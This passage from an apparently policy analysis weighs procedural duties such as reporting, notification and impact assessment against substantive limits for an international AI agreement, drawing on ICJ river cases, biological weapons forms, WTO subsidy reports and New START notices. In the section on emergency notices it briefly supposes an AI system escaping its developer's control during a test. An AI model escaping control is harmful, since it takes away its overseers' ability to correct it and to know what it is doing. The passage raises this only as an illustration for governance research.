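Exposure restrains a state only if its rivals can tell whether its reports are true and will impose serious consequences for violations. The Washington Naval Treaty largely failed to meet either condition. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk ended better. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, required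 early-warning radars to stand near the edge of the country, and this one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes recount that Washington raised the matter for years and tied it to future arms agreements, until Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Both sides could tolerate the delay because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain, but AI developers could train several generations of models in the same time.

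A required review may also change minds inside the government that carries it out. When the Reagan administration was developing missile defences in space, Congress insisted that tests respect the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review every test, and Chayes and Chayes say that it applied its rules conscientiously. But its lawyers were enforcing a ban and had the support of Congress. Lawyers enforcing only a reporting duty could check little more than whether a report was complete. The review is also unlikely to have reassured Moscow, because its rules were secret. For a review to have this effect between rivals, each side needs officials who doubt a project and have the standing to slow it down. The results must also be visible from outside if the review is to reassure the other side.

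Lawsuits depend on courts that can rule against their own government, and on plaintiffs who know enough to sue. Treaties become part of domestic law in the United States and many other countries, but this gives them limited protection. Chayes and Chayes quote a 1972 ruling, *Diggs v. Shultz*, in which an American appeals court said that Congress can denounce a treaty and the other branches can do nothing about it. Judges would also seldom hear about a secret military project. If only one of two rivals has independent courts, lawsuits restrain that country alone, so it has good reason to keep the treaty out of its courts.

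Notifications can speed up detection by giving inspectors and intelligence agencies something to compare with what they see. Once a state has declared its data centres, an undeclared one is suspicious whatever it is for. This works only if the other side has information that the reporting state does not control, and enough time to use it. According to Chayes and Chayes, Carter administration officials wanted to be able to identify a significant evasion of an arms treaty in time to respond effectively. For AI, that time could be very short. Based on the figures in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 1,600 H100 chips would reach its training cap in about a week.

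Reports can serve as evidence for later limits only if they show something about where the danger begins, which a list of training runs by size does not. States must also report candidly even when this could lead to limits on themselves, and then either agree to those limits or have given some body the power to impose them. Chayes and Chayes are hopeful that states will agree, because they think states sometimes discover their interests while negotiating. In 1985, states promised only to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, through research, shared information and compatible policies. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), states negotiated a 50 per cent cut in CFC use under the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues object that most of the reductions came before states had ratified the protocol, so the limit may have recorded a change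 that was already under way.

### A toy comparison

The formula below is an illustration made for this text, not a result from the literature. It compares a limit now with procedures now and a limit later. Procedure first is better when

p · C · R > (1 − p) · h · H · D · (1 − r)

The left side is the expected loss from a mistaken limit, where p is the chance that an early limit is mistaken, C is the loss it causes each year, and R is the number of years needed to revise it. The right side is the expected harm from waiting. For a sound limit, h is the yearly chance of a harm that the limit would have prevented, H is the size of that harm, D is the delay in years, and r is the share of the harm that procedures would prevent anyway.

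This example uses p = 0.5, C = 10, R = 6, h = 0.02, H = 1000, D = 4 and r = 0.25, with C and H in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. None of these numbers is an estimate. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 6 = 30, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1000 × 4 × 0.75 = 30, so the two policies are equally good. The table shows how the right side changes with the delay and with the share of harm that procedures prevent. The procedure-first policy is better wherever the right side is below 30.

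| Delay before limits (D) | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 years | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 years | 80 | 60 | 40 |

With a two-year delay, starting with procedural duties is better even if they prevent no harm. With an eight-year delay, it is better only if they prevent more than 62.5 per cent of the harm.

The time needed to revise a limit matters just as much. If the cap expired after two years, R would be 2 and the left side would fall to 10. Even a two-year delay would then be too long at r = 0.25. The case for starting with procedural duties therefore depends heavily on limits being hard to correct, and expiry dates of the kind Koremenos studies would weaken that case. The size of the harm can outweigh everything else. If H is ten times larger, the right side of the original example rises to 300, and people's estimates of the worst harms from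 AI differ by far more than a factor of ten.

The formula leaves out the burdens of procedures, including any secrets that reports reveal to rivals. It treats D as fixed, though reports could shorten the delay by producing evidence or lengthen it by giving governments an excuse to wait. It also assumes that the later limit will be a good one, and that a badly drawn limit is burdensome and prevents no harm. But a cap that is too low might prevent a great deal of harm, and one that is too high might impose almost no burden while the harm continues. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Multiplying a small chance by a large loss also treats extinction as different from other accidents only in size, which many people would reject.

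Finally, the formula assumes that states would sign a limit today and obey it. If the tariff model applies here, a deep limit would need to be enforced with heavy punishment, which states might be unwilling to impose. If a signed limit prevented only half the harm that full compliance would, the right side of the original example would fall from 30 to 15, and starting with procedural duties would again be better.

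## What courts have ruled about procedural duties

States that broke procedural duties have faced few consequences in court. The International Court of Justice has twice found that a government went ahead with a large project without taking the procedural steps it owed a neighbouring state. Both times the judges declared the breach but ordered no further remedy for it, and the project stayed in place. International judges have since described these duties in stricter terms, but only in advisory opinions, which are not binding.

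These cases concern a factory, a road and the climate, not AI, but the duties in them have the structure that writers who favor starting with procedural duties want for AI.

### Pulp mills on the River Uruguay

A 1975 treaty sets out what Argentina and Uruguay must do before either builds anything on their border river that might seriously harm the other. The state planning the project must inform a joint river commission before granting an initial environmental permit. The commission has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage. If the commission finds that it might, or cannot decide, the state must notify its neighbour and supply an impact assessment. The two sides then have 180 days to negotiate, and building may not start in the meantime.

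Uruguay approved two pulp mills, in October 2003 and February 2005, without informing the commission, which had asked for the information several times. It gave Argentina the impact assessments only after issuing the permits, and authorised construction before the negotiating period had ended. Argentina sued in May 2006. One of the mills opened in November 2007, and the International Court of Justice issued its judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, in April 2010.

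The International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, and by 11 to 3 that it had not breached its substantive duties to protect the river. Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill, pay for losses in tourism and farming, and guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future, but the court ordered none of these. It treated its finding of wrongful conduct as "satisfaction", a legal remedy that acknowledges a wrong without reversing it or compensating for it.

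The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but refused to order the mill demolished, because the treaty required Uruguay to wait during negotiations without giving Argentina a veto. Once the talks failed in February 2006, Uruguay was free to build. If it had followed every step, it could still have opened the same mill, perhaps a little later. Argentina argued that Uruguay had known the risk. In 2006, when the court declined to order an interim halt, Uruguay had said that it might have to dismantle the mills if it lost the case.

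Some lawyers think the court separated procedure from substance too sharply. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the distinction artificial and blame it for ruling out any remedy beyond satisfaction. Vinuesa, in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, objected that the majority had looked for substantive breaches only in the period after the mill opened, when Uruguay had already committed one by authorising mills in such a sensitive place. The majority refused a stronger remedy partly because it found no substantive breach, so agreeing with him would have made that refusal harder to justify.

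Others complained about the delay in the case, which took almost four years. The Bretton Woods Project's *Court finds fault with IFC-backed paper mill* (2010) quotes an Argentine campaign group as saying that the verdict came "much too late", because the mill had been running since 2007.

The judgment shows that a procedural breach can be much easier to prove than harm. The judges established the breach by comparing the dates of permits with the dates of notices. Argentina tried to prove harm with evidence of malformed microscopic animals, clams that had lost fat, and dioxin in fish, but the judges found no clear link between any of these and the mill. They also refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay as a precaution. Uruguay still had to keep monitoring the mill, and both states had to keep working through the commission.

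### A road without an impact assessment

Five years later, in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice decided two joined cases about the San Juan River, which runs along part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the river, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica was building a road beside it. The court held that the dredging carried no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out an assessment. The court found that the road did carry such a risk, because it was a large project close to the river, deforestation made erosion likely, and the area contained two internationally important wetlands.

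Costa Rica had studied the road's effects only after starting work. The court held that an assessment must come before construction, and saw no emergency that justified building at once. Costa Rica had therefore breached its duty to assess, even though the road contributed at most about 2 per cent of the river's sediment and Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. Again the only remedy was a declaration. The judges refused to order compensation or restoration, to appoint experts to evaluate the harm, or to forbid Costa Rica from building more without an assessment.

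In the same judgment, the court imposed a heavier remedy on Nicaragua for a different breach. Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed soldiers on Costa Rican territory, and the court held that it owed compensation for the material damage. A missing assessment rarely causes damage that a court can value in money. Nicaragua had also dug two of the channels in breach of an interim order from the court, so even a quick order may not stop a determined government.

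The court did not examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua about the road, because Costa Rica had not carried out the assessment. Brunnée thinks the judges probably saw the duties as a sequence, in which a state has to notify only after an assessment has found a risk. On that reading, a state that skips the assessment commits one breach instead of two, and its neighbour gets no notice. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring notification of every training run above a compute threshold, whether or not anyone has assessed the run.

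### Can a state breach the duty to prevent harm without causing any?

The judges in the road case disagreed about whether skipping an assessment breaches only the duty to assess or also the wider duty to prevent harm. Joan Donoghue and John Dugard each wrote a separate opinion on this. Brunnée reports that Donoghue thought a state could be responsible for planning a project carelessly even if no damage followed. Donoghue based the need for an assessment on due diligence and doubted that customary international law (rules that bind states through their general practice, without a treaty) contained a separate duty to assess. She also saw little use in distinguishing procedural from substantive duties.

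Dugard thought customary international law contained a separate duty to assess wherever there was a risk of cross-border harm. He feared that if the duty came only from due diligence, a state could skip the assessment, wait for the trial, and then argue that it had never needed one because nobody had proved any harm. He accused the majority of the same backward-looking reasoning.

His worry seems especially relevant to AI. If some training runs carry a small chance of disaster, most of those runs will still end without one, and a court judging in hindsight would excuse nearly all of them. A treaty can prevent this by explicitly stating the duty to assess and tying it to something states can check beforehand, such as the size of the run. Failing to assess would then be a clear breach under either judge's theory.

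In Brunnée's reading, the majority split the duty to prevent harm in two. It treated careful steps to prevent harm as separate procedural duties, and held that a state breaches the substantive duty only if significant harm occurs. She says environmental lawyers had commonly believed otherwise. In her view, the court made it clearer when a state must assess and notify, but less clear how those duties relate to preventing harm. The distinction matters in practice because in both cases the judges refused stronger remedies when they found only a procedural breach.

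### How due diligence connects procedure to substance

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal, a separate international court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties when they sponsor activities such as mining on the international seabed. As Brunnée explains, the Chamber treated due diligence as a standard that changes over time and with the risk involved. It also made precaution part of that standard, so a state is not diligent if it disregards plausible signs of danger, even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The International Court of Justice did not take up this idea in 2015, but it would suit AI, where a government could otherwise defend doing nothing by pointing to unsettled science.

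In its 2024 opinion on climate change, the tribunal went further and told states to consider the likelihood and severity of harm together, and to set up laws, administrative procedures and enforcement to control the activities that cause it. It said that states with greater resources must do more, and that due diligence is particularly relevant when private companies carry out most of the activity, as they do in AI.

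The International Court of Justice drew on both opinions in its July 2025 climate opinion, which the United Nations published as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The court agreed with the Chamber about precaution. It also said that states show due diligence through both substantive measures, such as regulating emissions, and procedural ones, such as assessing risks and notifying others. A state can be responsible for failing at either kind separately. States must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, and they owe more care when the harm is more likely and serious.

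The court also made clear that a state can act unlawfully without causing damage. To obtain compensation, an injured state must show damage and a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and that damage. Even without damage, a court can require the state at fault to stop the breach and carry out its duty. Where the duty protects a common good such as the climate, states that have suffered no injury can demand this too. The ruling moves towards Donoghue and Dugard's position because it treats carelessness as wrongful in itself. It would have done little for Argentina, because the judges in its case found that Uruguay's procedural breaches were already over and there was nothing to stop. A state that complains about an AI training run after it has finished could be in the same position.

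It is unclear how much of this law applies to AI. The court recalled its 1949 ruling that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. That principle is not limited to pollution and might apply to a cyberattack by an AI system. It is much less clear that the principle would require a state to assess a training run, so the drafters of an AI agreement would be wise to include that duty in the text.

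### How free the Paris Agreement leaves states

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines binding procedures with targets that states choose for themselves. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set the targets in the treaty, requiring industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Under Paris, each state must prepare, communicate and maintain a "nationally determined contribution" (its own climate target and plans) and submit a new one every five years. The 2025 opinion classes this duty as procedural and as an obligation of result.

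Each state must also pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting its target. This duty is substantive but is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes its best efforts and still misses the target has not broken the agreement.

The court rejected some governments' argument that the content of the targets was entirely up to them. Under the agreement, each new target "will" go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", and the judges read "will" as a requirement. Each target must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the shared temperature goal, and all the targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The standard for an adequate contribution depends on a country's past emissions, development and circumstances. A state does not meet its duty by filing a target as a formality, and a court with jurisdiction could order it to replace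 an inadequate one.

This duty is much stronger than the wording about preparing and communicating targets might suggest. But the court did not set a number for any state, and the clearest test applies to all the targets together. When the combined targets fall short, each government can blame the others, and a judge would have to decide each country's fair share before finding any one target inadequate. The agreement's compliance committee cannot make these decisions, because it is meant to be non-adversarial and non-punitive and has no power to settle disputes or provide remedies.

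The judges could limit national choice largely because the Paris Agreement contains a shared goal. If a treaty only required reports on AI training runs, a court would have much less to measure a state's conduct against. But governments that believed they were free to choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement learned ten years later that the court thought they had accepted a standard. A government that wants to stay free to set its own policy may now be more reluctant to sign an AI treaty with broad language about safety or ambition.

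The opinion also shows that parties can tighten a treaty quite easily when they agree. The Paris Agreement's text aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The parties committed themselves more firmly to 1.5°C at meetings in 2021 and 2023, and the court treated those decisions as agreements about what the treaty means. It therefore read 1.5°C as the primary goal, even though the parties had not formally amended the treaty. This example concerns a substantive goal, so it does not show that procedural duties are any easier to revise.

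### The high seas treaty

The high seas biodiversity treaty, in force since January 2026, gives other states less influence over the final decision than its many assessment duties might suggest. A state must screen an activity planned in the ocean beyond national waters if the effects may be more than minor or transitory, or if they are unknown or poorly understood. It must carry out a full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. It must also consult others and publish its report.

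The state in charge of the activity then decides for itself whether it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm, and it may approve the activity only if it finds that it has. An AI agreement could usefully borrow the rule that poorly understood effects are a reason to look more closely. If it also let the state in charge decide, a government could assess its own training run, hear every objection and still go ahead.

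### What this means for procedure first

Brunnée argues that breaches of procedural duties are easier to establish than harm, and that holding states to these duties can sometimes prompt them to correct harmful conduct. She adds in *International Environmental Law and Community Interests* (2016) that procedure can help where substantive rules are vague or states are reluctant to invoke them. The river cases support her point about proof, but they give much less support to the hope that a ruling will change what a state does, since the mill and the road both remained.

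Treaty drafters could ask for stronger remedies. The 2025 opinion confirms that the general rules on remedies apply only where states have not agreed on special ones. An AI agreement could therefore require a state to suspend a training run until it has completed a missing assessment. It could also extend any waiting period until a dispute is over. In *Pulp Mills*, the ban on building ended with the negotiations because the treaty did not provide for anything longer. Such clauses would give procedures more force, but they would also be temporary limits, which some supporters of procedure first may not want. (National courts can already do something similar. American judges, for example, can hold up a project until an agency has finished its environmental review.)

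A better remedy helps only if a court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Argentina and Uruguay had consented in their river treaty, and Costa Rica and Nicaragua through a regional treaty and separate declarations. Fewer than half of United Nations members have declared that they accept the court's jurisdiction in general. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China does not have one. Unless the two countries agreed to a clause accepting the court's jurisdiction, neither could sue the other there for failing to report a training run.

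Cases that reach judgment are also a poor sample of how procedural duties work. The International Court of Justice noted that Argentina and Uruguay had resolved their earlier differences through the river commission without going to court. The mill dispute was the exception in about three decades of cooperation. Judgments don't record the projects that governments moved or cancelled after a neighbour objected privately, or the breaches that nobody discovered. A state may never learn about a training run in a rival's data centre, whereas Argentina could easily see a pulp mill on the opposite bank of the river.

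## How often states file the reports they owe

Court judgments cover the rare cases in which a missing notice or study led to a lawsuit. Filing records also cover ordinary years, and they show that governments often fail to send reports they have promised, including some that a treaty requires. Compliance varies widely between agreements. The United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notices about their nuclear forces in twelve years, but most members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are late with their reports on subsidies.

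A count of reports shows only whether states filed them, not whether the reports were accurate or the states showed restraint. CAREC's *WTO Notification Requirements Background and Procedures*, a set of training slides from a Central Asian economic programme, treats timeliness, quality and completeness as separate parts of compliance. A state can file a false report on time, or truthfully report a dangerous project and continue it.

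### The biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons entirely but provides no inspectors to check compliance. In 1986 its parties tried to make up for this with confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or notifications meant to reduce suspicion between states. The practice came from Cold War Europe. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states could still hold large military manoeuvres but agreed to announce any involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

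The Biological Weapons Convention's reports are a set of annual forms, due by 15 April, about the previous calendar year. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The parties called the forms "politically binding", but still disagree about whether that makes filing compulsory or only encouraged.

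Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, report that no more than half of the parties filed in any year before 2021. The share has risen since. They count 104 reports for 2023. In 2024 a record 113 states filed, about 60 per cent of the parties. The BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 reports for 2025 by 12 September and expected a new record, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

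The totals include many late reports. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, said at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) that only 67 states had met the April 2025 deadline, up from 39 in 2020. 63 states had filed in each of the past six years.

Training seems to have helped. The unit had run 55 training events since 2022, and the number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Feakes credited this outreach and growing interest among governments, but warned that the gains could be reversed because voluntary donations pay for most of the work. The first report is the hardest, since officials have to find out which laboratories and ministries hold the information, and some have no legal power to demand it. States that file once usually keep filing. Shearer and colleagues found that, of the 128 states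 that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years.

Shearer and colleagues also interviewed 53 experts from 24 countries, 38 of them members of national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information in the reports. Several said that states share only what they want to, and some thought a government was unlikely to report anything incriminating or that others could not already find out. Some errors are innocent, because officials disagree about what counts as biodefence or translate a term differently. But nobody is responsible for checking a report or asking its author about a discrepancy. The delegates did see one domestic benefit, because filling in the forms taught governments about their own laboratories and the gaps in their laws.

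The interviews are weaker evidence about why states don't file reports. Of the 23 delegation interviews, 17 were with regular filers and two were with states that had rarely or never filed. The support unit has also learned little from the states that don't file.

Few people read the reports. When the unit polled about 60 national officials at a workshop, 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent did so regularly, though Feakes cautioned that the sample was not representative. States can write their reports in any of six languages, and one interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's budget. Outsiders could do some of the reading, but only 31 of the 104 reports for 2023 were public. In 2025 about 65 per cent of filers still restricted theirs to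 other governments.

Russia's record shows why filing counts are an unreliable measure of compliance. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987, which would rank it among the best if compliance were judged by filing. But in the first of those years the Soviet Union was still running its secret weapons programme, whose existence Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

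### Can the parties revise the forms?

These forms should be easy to change because they are not part of the treaty text. No parliament has to ratify a new version, and the parties can agree on one at a review conference, which they hold about every five years. They expanded the forms considerably in 1991. In 2011 they deleted a form about contacts between scientists and trimmed or adjusted others, and they have changed nothing since. Feakes described the 2011 changes as minor, which would make 1991 the last significant revision.

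Biology has changed a lot in that time. The experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the forms focus on the highest-containment laboratories, although much of the worrying research happens at lower levels. Companies and universities now have capabilities that once belonged to large state programmes. Work that once needed large-scale production can now be done on a small scale, so a laboratory's floor space and staff numbers are a weaker guide to what it does. An AI reporting form that relied on a compute threshold would probably go out of date much faster.

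The parties know about these problems. One obstacle to fixing them is a trade-off that CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes: simpler forms might bring in less useful information, but more demanding ones might bring in fewer reports. The larger obstacle is that changes need consensus, and proposing a change to a form can also be a way of accusing someone. Russia wants states to declare military biological work they do in other countries, but some interviewees thought its motives were political. One said the information would be interesting in principle, but that they could not take the proposal seriously and feared its use in disinformation.

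A working group has been discussing the forms, among other subjects, since 2023. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 governments could not agree on whether a paragraph about improving the exchange should list past proposals. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that they provisionally settled the wording on 21 August, after Iran and the United States both asked for more time. No form changed as a result. The wording stands only if governments accept the group's whole report at its last session, due to open on 7 December 2026. A review conference must then act on the report in 2027. The group's chair has warned that if the conference only starts another process, the results of that process might have to wait for the next conference in 2032.

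The need for consensus has held up more than the forms. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure at their annual meeting in December 2025. The meeting had three days available but closed on the first.

The support unit used donor money to set up an online filing platform in 2018 and to rebuild it in 2024 with better search and machine translation. It could improve how states file without a new agreement, but only the parties can change the questions on the forms.

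Consensus does not always prevent revision. The Helsinki states also worked by consensus, and in Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold for announcing manoeuvres from 25,000 troops to 13,000, doubled the notice period to 42 days and added inspections. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and wanted better relations with the West. The parties that have to agree on the biological forms have less in common, and those forms have stayed almost the same for 35 years. Procedural duties, like limits, can therefore become hard to change.

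### Arms transfers, subsidies and climate reports

Since the early 1990s, the United Nations has asked all its members to report their yearly imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks and warships, to its Register of Conventional Arms. Reporting is voluntary. More than 120 governments reported each year at the peak in the early 2000s, but well under half of members now do. The register has been easier to update than the biological forms because groups of experts review it every few years. In 2003, for example, governments extended it to smaller artillery and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

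The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to file a very similar report. The ATT Secretariat calculates that 72 per cent have now reported for 2021, up from 62 per cent at an earlier count, because late reports keep arriving. It also finds that 63 per cent have filed every report they owed. This is a much better record than the register's, and the treaty's legal force may be part of the reason, but governments that join it are probably more willing than others to disclose their arms sales. Even so, 31 per cent of the reports are open only to other parties, and for 2024, according to the secretariat's figures, 41 of 78 reports went on to the UN Register.

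Subsidy reports show how little legal force can achieve alone. WTO members must notify the organisation of their subsidies, and a member that thinks it has none to report must file a "nil" notification. Williams (2016), in *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies*, reported that 89 members had not made the notification due in June 2015, some 16 months after the deadline. Another 63 still had not made the one for 2013. Ten years later the position was no better. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) gives 100 members, out of 166, as not having filed for 2025 by the end of April 2026. (That count came only ten months after the deadline, so the two figures do not show that compliance has got worse.)

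The WTO responds partly with training, including a 2026 workshop for officials from developing countries who prepare the notifications. But a lack of staff cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also have a reason to disclose little. Competitors can use a subsidy report to identify programmes against which to impose duties or start a dispute. To reduce this fear, the rules state that notifying a subsidy does not prejudge whether it is legal. They also let members report one another's subsidies. In 2011 the United States notified the WTO of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones that it said those governments had left out. An AI agreement could include the same right, though outsiders can learn about many subsidies from published laws and budgets, and could learn far less about a secret training run.

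Under the Paris Agreement, states must file a transparency report every two years on their emissions and progress towards their climate targets. The first was due by 31 December 2024, with extra latitude for the poorest countries and small islands. Fewer than half of the parties met the deadline, but more than 100 had filed by the end of 2025. The second is due at the end of December 2026. The United States filed its first report in December 2024, and a month later Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the agreement.

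### Notices of emergencies

Compliance with a duty to notify others of an emergency is harder to assess, because researchers can count the notices states sent but don't know how many events they should have reported. Researchers have to rely on emergencies that became public in some other way, which probably makes the record look worse than it is.

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement revised in 2005, give a state 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the state then has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO first learned of Covid-19 on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a Wuhan health authority's website and from other open sources. It asked China for confirmation the next day and received an answer on 3 January. The regulations allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports and to demand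 verification. Without that power, it would have had to wait for China to report the outbreak.

South Africa followed the regulations when it told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, very soon after its scientists had identified it. Within days Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Their governments wanted to protect their own people, but they gave every other health ministry a reason to hesitate before reporting an outbreak. An AI developer or government that promptly reports a dangerous failure might likewise face restrictions that a quieter rival avoids.

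The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was a response to the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union announced only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. States negotiated the convention within five months. It requires a state to notify others at once of an accident if radiation may cross a border and affect their safety, but lets it choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

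Japan did report on Fukushima in 2011, though the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency flew to Tokyo within a week to press for better information. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that its plant was responsible, and no state ever reported an accident. Both then and after Chernobyl, other countries knew something had happened because radiation drifted across their borders. If an AI system escaped its developer's control during a test, the developer might be the only one to know.

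### Exchanges between military rivals

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, had one of the best notification records of any agreement. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, and required them to tell each other when, for example, a missile moved between bases or left the factory. They also exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year. Each missile had its own identifying number, and each side could check the lists against what was at the base through up to 18 inspections a year, as well as by satellite. A government that sent a false notice therefore ran a real risk of being caught, and each government wanted to keep receiving the other's notices.

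The exchange ended for reasons mostly unrelated to missiles. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia stopped sending notices. The United States began withholding most of its own in June. The treaty expired in February 2026.

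Russia gave up the procedures but said in 2023 that it would still keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. People who want AI agreements to begin with procedures often assume that states will find them easier to accept than limits. That may be true when states sign, but in a crisis a government may be quicker to stop giving information to an enemy than to start building weapons it has no immediate use for. Without the notices and inspections, the other side also finds it harder to tell whether the limits are being kept.

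Moscow and Washington continued one part of the exchange: under a separate agreement from 1988, they still warned each other before test launches of long-range missiles. Each has a strong interest in preventing the other from mistaking a test for an attack, however bad relations become, and the notice reveals little that radar would not show minutes after launch.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to many more countries. About 145 states have joined this politically binding code and promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. Most of them have no ballistic missiles. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have them but have not joined. The number of members therefore overstates the code's coverage, as the number of parties to an AI agreement would if 150 countries without large data centres joined and one with many did not. China has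 sometimes given notice anyway. In September 2024 it told the United States and some other governments before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning.

### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, imposes a procedural duty on states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. They must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers weapons that use AI and binds more than 170 states.

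No filing record exists, because the article does not require a state to publish its review or even to tell anyone that it carried one out. A few governments have described their procedures, including the United States, which reviews its weapons without being a party to the protocol. Most parties have disclosed nothing, so they may be reviewing every weapon in secret or ignoring the duty altogether. Drafters who want a duty to assess AI systems could avoid this uncertainty with little extra work by also requiring a short notice that the assessment has taken place, giving the date and the office responsible. The assessment itself could stay secret.

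### What separates good records from poor ones

The filing rates are hard to compare, because officials count them at different times and late reports keep raising them. The latest useful figures are these:

| Report | Legally binding? | States that had filed | Time after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons forms due in April 2025 | No | 108 of 189 (57 per cent) | 5 months |
| WTO subsidy notifications for 2025 | Yes | 66 of 166 (40 per cent) | 10 months |
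| First Paris Agreement transparency reports | Yes | Under half of the parties | None |
| Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2021 | Yes | 72 per cent | More than 3 years |

States have a better record of filing the biological forms than the subsidy notifications, though only the notifications are legally required. A legal duty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to get states to report. Binding duties may still produce more reports than voluntary ones on the same subject, as the two arms-trade reports suggest.

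A lack of capacity explains some of the gaps. The fall in the number of states that had never sent a biological report fits the view of Chayes and Chayes, described earlier, that governments often fail to comply because they lack money or expertise. Training may not explain the whole fall, because the pandemic also made ministries more interested in biology during those years. A lack of capacity also cannot explain why Russia stopped sending missile notices after doing so for twelve years.

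That decision better fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, who expect states to comply as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. Their argument would also explain why interviewees doubted that any state would report incriminating facts on a biological form, and why a government might be slow to list its subsidies. These duties differ too much for the comparison to prove the argument, but help with paperwork seems to work best for states with little to hide.

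It also matters whether anyone uses the reports. Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in the biological exchange, in which governments see little value in the forms because few others file or read them, so they put little effort into their own. American and Russian officials had strong reason to read each other's missile notices closely. With only two parties, each could also respond to a missing notice by withholding its own. That threat means little among 189 parties, where no country will stop filing because a distant one did. But reciprocity also means that the exchange ends if one side refuses to file.

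An agreement between the United States and China to notify each other of large training runs would have much in common with New START. Both governments have the staff to comply, and both would study whatever they received. They would probably exchange notices reliably while relations were tolerable, but might stop within months in a serious crisis. The agreement would lack inspections like New START's unless the two governments negotiated them, and satellite images can locate a data centre without showing what is running inside it.

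A worldwide system of annual AI reports would look more like the biological forms, and its reports could be out of date even if every state filed. The biological forms are due by mid-April and cover the previous calendar year. On that schedule, a training run that began in early January would first appear in a report more than fifteen months later, by which time the developer could have finished the model, released it and trained its successor.

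## Whether reporting duties change behaviour

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a reporting duty on conduct by comparing governments or companies that report with similar ones that report less or not at all. Several careful studies find improvements, some large. But in most of these cases a separate rule already governed the conduct itself, and none of the studies covers a government that reports secret work to a rival.

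### Torture and women's rights

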